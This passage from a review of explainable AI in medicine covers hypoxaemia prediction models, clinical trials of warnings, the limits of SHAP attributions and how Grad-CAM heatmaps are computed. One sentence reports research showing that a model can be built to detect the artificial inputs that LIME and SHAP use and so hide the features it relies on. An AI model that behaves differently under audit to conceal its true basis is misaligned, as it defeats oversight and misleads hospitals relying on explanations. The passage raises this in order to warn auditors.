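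The model may have outperformed the doctors partly because it relied more on recent oxygen readings. The team trained another model to imitate the doctors' unaided predictions, then compared its attributions with those of Prescience. Prescience depended strongly on recent oxygen readings, while the doctors seemed to give about as much weight to exhaled carbon dioxide and ventilation pressure as to oxygen. This comparison is tentative because the imitation model had only 523 training examples for the five-minute task, but the follow-up by Erion and colleagues supports it. They built a model that used only the previous hour of oxygen readings, one per minute. On the same number of test points, it had an AUC of 0.73, against 0.66 for anaesthetists who could see all the recorded data. These readings were thus enough for about half of Prescience's advantage over unaided doctors. Erion and colleagues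 wonder whether doctors might predict better if they saw less data.

Erion and colleagues also explained three models that had almost identical AUCs, between 0.86 and 0.87. In all three, a recent drop in oxygen generally raised the predicted risk. However, the explanations for one model, a convolutional network, sometimes showed risk rising and falling in large waves while the patient's oxygen was slowly increasing. They could not say for certain why. Models that perform equally well can evidently have different explanations, some of which would be hard for a doctor to use.

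### Later hypoxaemia models

Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations, and the university said in 2018 that Prescience was not quite ready for operating theatres. No such trial of Prescience seems to have appeared since. Other groups have continued to build hypoxaemia models, often for patients whose oxygen can drop quickly. In *Machine learning-based prediction of intraoperative hypoxemia for pediatric patients* (2023), Park, Lee and colleagues used readings taken every two seconds to predict hypoxaemia in children one minute ahead. *Hypoxemia prediction model based on XGBoost during sedation for gastrointestinal endoscopy* covers 647 patients, 72 of whom had an oxygen level below 95% at some point. BMI was again the most important factor, followed by waist circumference.

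A model may perform differently outside the hospital that supplied its training data. Neither Prescience nor the model by Park and colleagues was tested at an outside hospital, but Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*. They trained four models on data from children at a hospital in Seoul and tested them there and at a hospital in Daejeon. XGBoost, the same kind of model as Prescience, had the highest AUC of the four in Seoul (0.86) and the lowest in Daejeon (0.79). The AUC of a transformer, a type of neural network, rose from 0.79 in Seoul to 0.85 in Daejeon.

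Even the models with better AUCs raise many false alarms. Baek and colleagues also report a measure that roughly averages the share of correct alarms over all possible alarm thresholds. XGBoost scored 0.18 in Seoul and 0.04 in Daejeon, where no model exceeded 0.07. The study included only children whose oxygen dropped below 95% at least once during surgery. Among all children having operations, events would be rarer, so the share of correct alarms would probably be even lower.

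### Tests with other complications

*Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension* (Palla, Hyland and colleagues, 2022) is the closest successor to the Prescience test. It concerns low blood pressure in the recovery room, and its team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, included two of the Prescience authors. Nine anaesthetists who were not investigators on the study each reviewed 192 recorded cases. They first estimated the risk unaided, then saw the model's prediction with its five most important SHAP factors and could revise their estimate. Their AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.74, while the model alone had 0.82. The results follow the same pattern as the Prescience test, and the design has the same main gap, because the anaesthetists again saw the prediction and the factors together.

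The doctors also told Palla and colleagues that they valued the system most when it drew their attention to a risk they had not expected. The list of factors was little help when they disagreed with the prediction. One said that looking at the factors "did not get me closer to confidence one way or the other". This is discouraging, because doctors most need an explanation when they disagree with a prediction. However, only four of the nine doctors gave full interviews.

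*Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger test, a randomised trial at a hospital in St Louis. Clinicians in a remote control room reviewed patients' records during real operations. For a random half of the reviews, they could see a model's predicted risks of death and kidney injury, along with the main factors and their Shapley values. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports the results, which cover 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians.

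Clinicians who saw the predictions agreed with the model considerably more often, but they were not clearly more accurate. Their AUC for death was 0.79 with the predictions and 0.78 without. For kidney injury it was 0.73 with them and 0.69 without, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.06). The trial does not rule out a useful benefit, because the confidence intervals for both outcomes include 0.07, which Fritz and colleagues had set as the smallest improvement that would matter clinically. But the gains were much smaller than in the Prescience test, which used a few doctors and selected cases from operations that had finished long before.

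This trial did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction either. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed the field in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* and found no prospective trial that had compared perioperative outcomes between a model with explanations and the same model without them.

### Do warnings improve outcomes?

The best evidence on whether early warnings help patients comes from studies of low blood pressure during surgery, because commercial warning systems for it already exist. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which patients whose doctors had such a system spent a median of 8 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 33 minutes under standard care. A warning can therefore change what happens during an operation,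 at least when doctors have an effective treatment available.

Whether patients end up healthier is less clear. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) tested one commercial system in 917 patients at 28 hospitals. When the system's score exceeded 80, doctors followed a protocol that used further measurements to find the likely cause and choose between fluids and drugs. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of these patients and 7.0% of those receiving standard care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Overall complications were slightly more common with the warnings, at 31.9% against 29.7%. The trial did not record blood pressure during surgery or how closely doctors followed the protocol, so the warnings may have failed to reduce low blood pressure, or may have reduced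 it without protecting the kidneys.

The control-room trial in St Louis was part of a larger trial that compared remote support with usual care in about 69,000 patients. The support included real-time alerts and reviews of patients' records. According to *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care*, 3.2% of patients in each group had respiratory failure after surgery, and the rates of kidney injury (7.0% with support and 7.1% without) and delirium (32.6% and 32.1%) were also nearly the same.

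## Can clinicians rely on a list of contributing factors?

If a warning during surgery lists low tidal volume as its main factor, the anaesthetist could read this as "the model used the tidal volume to reach its prediction" or as "I should increase the tidal volume". Developers can test the first reading by running the model on altered inputs, but this cannot confirm the second, which depends on how the patient's body would respond.

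### Two sensors that always agree

Even the first interpretation is ambiguous when factors are correlated. Suppose a patient has oxygen sensors on her finger and ear that always agree, and the model uses only the finger sensor. The average predicted risk is 2%, and her low reading raises her predicted risk to 10%, so SHAP has 8 percentage points to divide.

The usual version of SHAP fills in unknown readings from any reference patient. It gives the finger sensor all 8 points and the ear sensor none, because changing the ear reading never changes the output. Another version fills in unknown readings only from patients who match on the known ones. A low ear reading always comes with a low finger reading, so in this version the output reaches 10% as soon as either reading is known. The sensor whose reading is revealed first gets all 8 points, and averaging over the two orders gives each sensor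 4.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the first version true to the model and the second true to the data. They argue that the two versions answer different questions, whereas some critics had treated the conflict between them as a basic flaw in SHAP. They trained a model on US survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use BMI. The first version gave BMI no share of the prediction, while the second gave it one because BMI is correlated with factors the model used. An auditor might want the second result, since a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

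Two further experiments by Chen and colleagues show when each version is useful. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers ranked the factors behind each borrower's prediction and replaced the top ones with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the ranking that was true to the model, which is the one a rejected applicant needs. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. The ranking that was true to the data found more of the 40, because the model tended to use only one gene from a correlated group.

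Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model the best choice for most explanations, and this seems right for a bedside warning. If the model uses only the finger sensor and that sensor slips off, the prediction is worthless, but an anaesthetist who sees both sensors on the list might think a second reading supports it. A list that is true to the model can still mislead her about the patient. Retraining might produce an equally accurate model that uses only the ear sensor, and its list would leave out the finger sensor, so a factor missing from the list may still be medically relevant.

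*Null importance* (2026) likewise argues that what a zero share means depends entirely on which version of Shapley values produced it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* so that researchers who publish attributions also report choices such as which version they used.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on the same predictions. Their models used data from criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For each pair of methods, they measured how many top factors the two lists shared, and how many of those also had the same rank or the same sign (raising or lowering the output).

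The lists often differed. For a seven-input neural network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. For the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more when they explained photographs divided into large regions. On average, 92% of the top regions appeared on both lists with the same sign.

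Some disagreement between attribution methods is harmless, because they measure different things. Suppose a model adds 0.1 points of risk for each year of age and 0.3 for each unit of BMI, and a patient is 30 years older than average with a BMI 2 units above average. The usual version of SHAP gives 3 points to age and 0.6 to BMI, so age ranks first. A gradient method, which measures the response to a small change, ranks BMI first. Both lists describe the model correctly, but a doctor who sees only one, with no note of what it measures, could easily misread it.

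People who use these methods professionally have no agreed way to choose between conflicting lists. Krishna and colleagues showed such lists to 25 researchers and data scientists. About a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one list concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the list matched their intuition, which tests whether a list is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts at work, and only two of them proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

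In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used records from Australian hospitals to predict whether adults on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours. They explained their models with SHAP and a method designed for neural networks. The explanations ranked the same factor first in 84% of cases, but shared the same top three factors, in any order, in fewer than 3%. For predictions of children's readmission, they shared the top factor in 55% of cases and the top two in fewer than 1%. Because the team explained two kinds of model, part of the disagreement may come from real differences in the factors the models use.

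Results for other diseases vary widely. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME shared one to four of their top five factors, depending on the model and the stage of disease. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest correlation between any two methods' rankings was only about 0.11. But *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that SHAP and LIME had the same top three factors: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. It concludes that these are "indisputably the core predictors".

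Attribution methods can agree with one another and still be wrong about the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for features inside a language model. Three methods, including SHAP, produced rankings that correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 in one part of the model, but the rankings corresponded poorly to the effects of altering those features.

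### How critical-care staff reacted to conflicting lists

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Each saw two cases in which a model had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. For each prediction, two methods each listed the three main contributing factors. In one case, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method didn't list it. In the other, both methods listed the trigger but ranked it differently.

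The conflict bothered the clinicians much less than it bothers researchers. They said they would treat an alert as a reason to examine the patient and form their own view of the cause. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Several thought explanations would be more useful to junior staff or in complicated cases. A few warned that an ambiguous factor could confuse them, and one senior doctor said that information out of context made him "less certain".

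This is a sensible way to use a reliable alarm. However, every prediction in the exercise was correct, so the interviews cannot show what clinicians would do if a convincing list accompanied a false alarm. Twelve of the 14 also said they would trust the tool more when it matched their own thinking, which could lead them to accept a wrong prediction with a plausible explanation. The interviews recorded opinions about two prepared cases and did not measure the decisions clinicians make on a ward.

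### What a share cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For example, suppose a model whose only input is blood potassium predicts a 10% risk for a patient and an average risk of 4% for the reference group. SHAP attributes the whole 6-percentage-point difference to potassium. It would do so whether the predicted risk rises or falls as potassium increases from the patient's level, because the attribution depends only on the patient's prediction and the average. A doctor therefore needs her medical knowledge that both high and low potassium are dangerous to work out which way to correct it.

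The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers SHAP and any other method that divides up the whole difference from the starting value and, when a model simply adds up separate effects, explains each effect separately. For any two ways the output might respond as a factor changes near the patient's value, such as rising and falling, there are two models, one responding each way, in which the factor gets the same share. Someone who knows nothing about the model except the share therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a random guess about how the output would respond.

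The theorem requires the reference group to include values outside the range of changes in question, which it nearly always does. It also requires a family of possible models whose output can bend freely, as that of neural networks can. Boosted trees change their output in steps, so they do not meet the theorem's exact conditions, but the potassium example works for them too.

The proof covers all possible models, but attributions might be more reliable for the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them clinical. They used attributions to judge whether raising a factor would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only inputs near the case in question, including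 LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would.

Developers can still learn a good deal about a model's behaviour despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all of these methods describe its behaviour correctly. For other models, the gradient is reliable for very small changes in the inputs. For a larger change, a developer can define the question precisely and run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten factors and a model whose output cannot change too steeply. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false positives.

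Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a developer can deliberately build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the features it uses. Both methods run the model on artificial patients, and a model that can distinguish these from real patients can treat them differently. A hospital should therefore not accept a vendor's attributions as proof that a model ignores a feature such as race.

### How defenders respond

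Defenders can accept most of this and still find attributions useful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as one of several ways to debug and validate a model. It also proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more closely. This would spare users some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations were faithful.

Testing the particular claim that matters is more direct. If an attribution suggests that a model depends on which hospital the patient is in, a developer can change the hospital in the patient's record, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes. The developer then uses the attribution to decide which tests to run first. The altered record must still describe a possible patient, which is hard to ensure when factors are closely linked.

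Stability tests measure whether an explanation stays the same when something that should not matter changes. Guillén and Frias-Martinez compared the SHAP rankings from their diagnostic and prognostic models of cognitive impairment. The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.94, and no factor changed sign. Brankovic and colleagues compared SHAP values for two kinds of model over five rounds of training. In the deterioration data, the leading factor had the same sign 99% of the time, but agreement fell to 86% for the top five factors and 58% for the whole list. The top of a list therefore seems more dependable than the bottom. However, stability does not guarantee faithfulness, because a method that always gave half the credit to the unused ear sensor would be perfectly stable.

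Brankovic and colleagues also compared each explanation with the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm. The top factor matched the trigger in 48% to 73% of correctly predicted cases, depending on the model and method. This rose to 75% to 80% when they excluded cases in which the top factor was administrative, such as length of stay. They argue that even an explanation that is right half the time could help a clinician who knows little about the patient. That may be true, but the test measures whether the list predicted the patient's problem. If the model relied on length of stay, a list headed by length of stay was faithful to the model but still failed the test.

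### Why a factor can raise the risk without causing harm

Even if an attribution is faithful and the model does use the factor, changing that factor may not help the patient. Oxygen flow was among the top five factors for the neural network that Brankovic and colleagues trained to predict deterioration. As with Prescience's oxygen settings, a high flow may be a sign of severe illness, and turning it down might lower the predicted risk while making the patient worse. A dangerous condition can also appear protective. One pneumonia model associated asthma with lower risk because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more intensively.

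The number of measurements can mislead in a similar way. The number of vital signs on record was another leading factor for deterioration, and the number of different laboratory tests was one for readmission. Nurses check patients more often when they are worried about them, and doctors order more tests when they suspect something. These counts can therefore help a model predict well, but taking fewer measurements would not protect the patient.

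A factor can also get a negative share when neither severity nor suspicion is involved. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, despite their doctor's instructions. In their simplified formula, glucose starts at 85, each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4, diabetes adds 40, and there is some random variation. Fifteen per cent of the patients have diabetes. Under these assumptions, a patient with a reading of 120 has about a 74% chance of having diabetes if she ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, but only about a 0.5% chance if she ate 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes.

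Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative share, and including it makes the prediction more accurate. But a large breakfast does not prevent diabetes. The data alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which a factor really is protective. People can tell the difference because they know that breakfast affects glucose but not whether someone already has diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that builds in such knowledge and gives breakfast no importance. Researchers must supply a diagram of what causes what, and the method assumes that no important common cause is missing, which hospital records seldom justify.

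The term "interventional" adds to the confusion. Researchers often use it for the version of SHAP that is true to the model, but the intervention only changes the numbers that go into the model. That may be enough for the rejected loan applicant, who wants the lender's score to change, but a patient wants to get better. Changing a patient's oxygen flow may also change her breathing and blood oxygen, whereas editing one number in her record leaves all the others as they were.

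Many clinical papers now warn against assuming that contributing factors are causes. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, which covers users of GLP-1 drugs, notes that its most influential factors may be markers of severe disease or complex treatment. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, says that causal claims would require prospective and mechanistic studies.

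### What evidence would justify an intervention

An attribution only names a factor, which is not enough for a clinician to choose a treatment. BMI is not a treatment, and "tidal volume" becomes one only when someone specifies how much to increase it and in which patients. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether those patients have fewer episodes of low oxygen with the increase than without it, because random assignment prevents severity or a doctor's suspicion from influencing who gets it.

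Where a trial is impractical, researchers can compare past patients who did and did not get the treatment. They need to know when treatment began and what the patients were like beforehand, including whatever led doctors to choose it. They also need enough similar patients who went without it. If every patient with very low oxygen received a high flow, researchers cannot tell from the records what would have happened to such patients on a low flow. Researchers have to use medical knowledge to choose which factors to adjust for, because adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can create false associations like the one between breakfast and diabetes.

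Either kind of study must use the patient's health as its outcome, not the model's score. Brankovic and colleagues require this, among other conditions, before trusting an explanation to guide treatment. When clinicians change a factor and the model's prediction changes, real-world results must agree with the new prediction.

Often the evidence already exists, and clinicians only need the list to direct their attention to it. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* ranks factors that predict cognitive decline, including walking speed. It cautions that making people walk faster would not necessarily lower their risk, and it uses existing guidelines for factors that people can change. Similarly, the protocol in the trial of blood-pressure warnings treated a high score as a prompt to look for the cause.

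## How does Grad-CAM produce a heatmap?

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping, a method for convolutional neural networks. Because single pixels have no medical meaning, the method uses a late layer, which responds to larger patterns.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern is present. In a chest X-ray model, one map might be high where there is a rounded edge and another where the lung has its normal texture, although most patterns can't be described this simply. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most complex ones that still have a position in the image. Later layers usually discard the positions.

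The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose a diagnosis and run the model to get its score, before the network converts scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient for every cell of every feature map, meaning how fast the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
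5. Set negative totals to zero.
6. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and overlay it in colour.

The formula for the weights is:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_k(p)}$$

The formula for the heatmap is:

$$H(p) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k w_k\,F_k(p)\Bigr)$$

Here *s* is the score for the chosen diagnosis, *F<sub>k</sub>(p)* is the value of feature map *k* in cell *p*, and *n* is the number of cells in a map. The weight of map *k* is *w<sub>k</sub>*, and *H(p)* is the heatmap's value in cell *p*. Taking the larger of zero and the sum replaces negative totals with zero.

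Grad-CAM is fast because it takes one run of the model and a partial pass backwards through it. Each diagnosis gets its own heatmap. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) produced ten heatmaps for every X-ray, one for each finding their model could report.

### An example with two maps

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each with 2×2 cells, and the diagnosis is pneumonia. The first map has a 4 in the top-left cell and zeros elsewhere. If its four gradients are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, its weight is 0.5. The second map has a 3 in the bottom-right cell and a weight of −1, so its pattern counts against pneumonia. The weighted sum is:

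$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Setting negative values to zero leaves only the 2, so the heatmap shows a coloured patch in the top-left corner. It omits the evidence against pneumonia, even though that value was larger in magnitude. If both patterns had been in the same cell, the total would have been −1 and the whole heatmap would have been blank.

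Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the image. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. This reasoning makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, where evidence for the dog distracts from the cat. It is less convincing in medicine, where a sign that counts against a diagnosis can matter as much as one that supports it. A SHAP list, by comparison, normally includes factors that lower the risk.

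The same paper describes a variant that shows what the first heatmap omits. It reverses the sign of every gradient, so the weights in the example become −0.5 and 1, the two cells become −2 and 3, and only the 3 remains in the heatmap. A display could show both heatmaps side by side.

### What averaging the gradients can hide

Averaging the gradients can put colour in the wrong place. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has a 4 in both the top-left and bottom-right cells. The gradient is 3 in the top-left cell, −1 in the bottom-right cell and 0 in the other two. The average is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both the top-left and bottom-right cells a 2, although raising the bottom-right value would lower the score.

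Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead. Their method, HiResCAM, gives 12 and −4 in this example. They prove that these products equal each cell's contribution to the score when the network computes the score as a weighted sum of all the cells in the last convolutional layer. In their chest CT examples for two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM, applied to the same model, highlighted the heart and the body wall.

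Many common networks, such as ResNets and DenseNets, avoid this problem. They average each feature map before computing the score, so every cell in a map has the same gradient and averaging the gradients changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce identical heatmaps. How much this step matters therefore depends on the network's final layers.

### Why heatmaps are coarse

Convolutional networks process an image on progressively smaller grids, and the last convolutional layer of a typical network has 7×7 cells. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide. Two older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used have 14×14 grids, with cells 16 pixels wide.

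The size of the grid cells matters for small findings. If software shrinks a chest X-ray 40 cm wide to 224 pixels, each cell of a 7×7 grid covers a square almost 6 cm across, and a nodule 1 cm across takes up less than 3% of that square. The heatmap can mark the part of the lung that contains the nodule, but it cannot separate the nodule from the ribs and blood vessels around it. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of radiologists on lung lesions, though they could not tell how much of the shortfall came from the model and how much from the heatmaps.

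The finished picture looks more precise than this because the software fills in values between cells to make a smooth overlay. The soft edges of a coloured patch come from that smoothing and do not trace anything in the lung. Each cell's value also depends on more of the image than the square beneath it, because every layer of filters combines values from neighbouring cells in the layer before.

Taking the maps from an earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at distinguishing between categories as they moved to earlier layers.

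### How colour scaling can make weak evidence look strong

Before adding colour, software usually rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. Grad-CAM has already set negative values to zero, so the lowest value is normally zero and the rescaling amounts to dividing by the highest. If the highest cell is 2 for one patient and 0.02 for another, both become 1 and appear in the same deep red, so the heatmaps don't show that the second patient's evidence is a hundred times weaker.

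*Visual-TCAV* (2024) measured this effect on maps that show where an image contains a particular concept. Rescaling each map separately substantially raised the apparent activation in images without the concept. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes a different distortion, caused by extreme values. If one cell has a value of 20 and several others have 2, the others reach only a tenth of the colour range and may look like background.

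A strong colour also doesn't mean that the model gives the diagnosis a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability for the dog's breed fell from 0.40 to about 10<sup>−20</sup>, yet the Grad-CAM map for the dog still highlighted the dog. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a doctor can see a clear heatmap for a diagnosis that the model gives almost no probability.

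One remedy is to use the same scale for every patient. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, did this for images of diseased barley grains. They set the top of the scale at the 99th percentile of values across a set of images, so that a few extreme values would not dominate. *CheXpedition* (2020) instead made chest X-ray heatmaps brighter when the predicted probability was higher. This is easier for a clinician to interpret, but the brightness repeats a number she may already have on the screen. The shared scale seems better for comparing the strength of evidence between patients.

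### Other ways to make a heatmap

A plain gradient map colours each pixel by how strongly the model's score responds to a small change in that pixel. The map is detailed but noisy, and *Chester* (2019), which describes a chest X-ray system, notes that the gradient can be high beside a nodule as well as on it. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients from several copies of the image, each with different random speckle added. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* used 25 such copies per image.

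Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image changes step by step from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one. As with SHAP, the shares it assigns to the pixels add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images, and they depend on the choice of baseline. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes. It requires no access to the network's internals, but covering a 224-by-224-pixel image in 10-pixel squares takes about 500 runs of the model.

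Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared attribution methods on images of malaria-infected blood cells. In their ResNet example, Grad-CAM produced a broad patch near the parasite, while Integrated Gradients scattered its highest values across the image. The patch is easier to read, but determining which map is more faithful to the model requires a separate test.

### What changes with a transformer

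Many newer image models are vision transformers, which do not have convolutional feature maps. A transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. At that patch size, a 224×224-pixel image gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Many transformers add a class token, which represents the whole image, and compute the diagnosis from it. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information between the tokens.

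To apply Grad-CAM, researchers put the patch tokens back in their original grid. The first numbers from all the tokens form one feature map, the second numbers form another, and so on. The rest of the calculation stays the same. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) gives formulas of this kind. The grid is finer than 7×7, but its positions correspond less reliably to locations in the image because, after several rounds of attention, the token for the top-left patch may contain information from anywhere in the image.

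Researchers also have to choose where in the network to take the tokens from. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidate points within each layer, each of which gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. The pneumonia study uses the end of the last layer, whereas a widely used software library takes the tokens just before a layer's attention step. If the model computes its diagnosis from the class token alone, the patch tokens no longer affect the score after the last attention step, so their gradients there are zero and the heatmap would be blank. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on transformers and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted it. Two papers that report using Grad-CAM may therefore have calculated different things.

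Some researchers use the attention weights themselves. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the class token. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that the resulting map is not tied to any particular output. For a breast MRI model, rollout would give the same map for "benign" as for "malignant", so the map cannot show why the model predicted one rather than the other. Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to make the map specific to a diagnosis. It produced more scattered maps than Grad-CAM did on blood cell and breast ultrasound images in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025).

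### Where, but not what or why

A faithful, sharp heatmap can show that the model used a lung nodule. It doesn't show whether the model responded to the nodule's size, ragged edge or density, or why that feature counted towards cancer. If a radiologist believes the nodule is an old scar, the heatmap gives her no reason to change her mind.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge the problem in one of their examples. Grad-CAM easily located a cat, but the map did not make clear why the network had predicted "tiger cat" in particular. They combined Grad-CAM with a pixel-level method to bring out details such as the stripes. This helps when the relevant feature is easy to recognise, but the viewer must still guess that the stripes mattered. The combined method has also performed poorly in later tests of faithfulness.

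Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees. Of the 46, 44 said they used important imaging features to explain a diagnosis to colleagues. Most also wanted a model to provide heatmaps, including 79% of the senior radiologists. But 86% of those senior radiologists wanted the model to use standard radiological terms and scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast images, which a heatmap cannot supply.

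For some outputs, there is no clear region for a heatmap to highlight. A radiologist who reports that a breast scan is clear relies on the whole image, because no single region shows that a lesion is absent. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied several attribution methods to a breast MRI model. Most of the maps for a malignant case highlighted the lesion, but the maps for a case with no lesion varied much more between methods.

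## Do heatmaps show what the model used?

A coloured patch on a chest X-ray suggests to a radiologist that something under the patch is abnormal and that the model used it. Researchers test heatmaps in three main ways, and a good result on one test can be weak evidence that the heatmap would do well on the others.

- Localisation: researchers compare the heatmap with a radiologist's outline of the abnormality.
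- Faithfulness: they alter the model or the image and check whether the heatmap matches what the model depends on.
- Robustness: they change something that shouldn't matter, for example by adding faint noise, and check whether the heatmap stays the same.

A faithful heatmap for the pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains would fail a localisation test, because it would mark the drain instead of the collapsed lung. If faulty software coloured the top of the lung on every X-ray, its heatmaps would often overlap the abnormality, because escaped air tends to collect there when a patient is upright. Those heatmaps would also be perfectly robust, even though they would contain no information about the model.

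### Scrambling what the network learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that would detect such software. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold everything it has learned. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change.

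They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient map that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the combination Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out a tiger cat's stripes, also failed. Both methods make sharp pictures, but much of the sharpness seems to come from edges in the photograph. An edge detector, which traces outlines without any trained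 model, produced very similar pictures.

Scrambling the network's top layers destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients maps, but the shape of a bird remained visible after several more layers were scrambled. A viewer who saw only the size of the values, and not their sign, might not notice that the network no longer worked.

Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended partly on the similarity measure. One measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps for one large network stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed, possibly because broad, smooth patches tend to look alike.

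### Objections to the scrambling test

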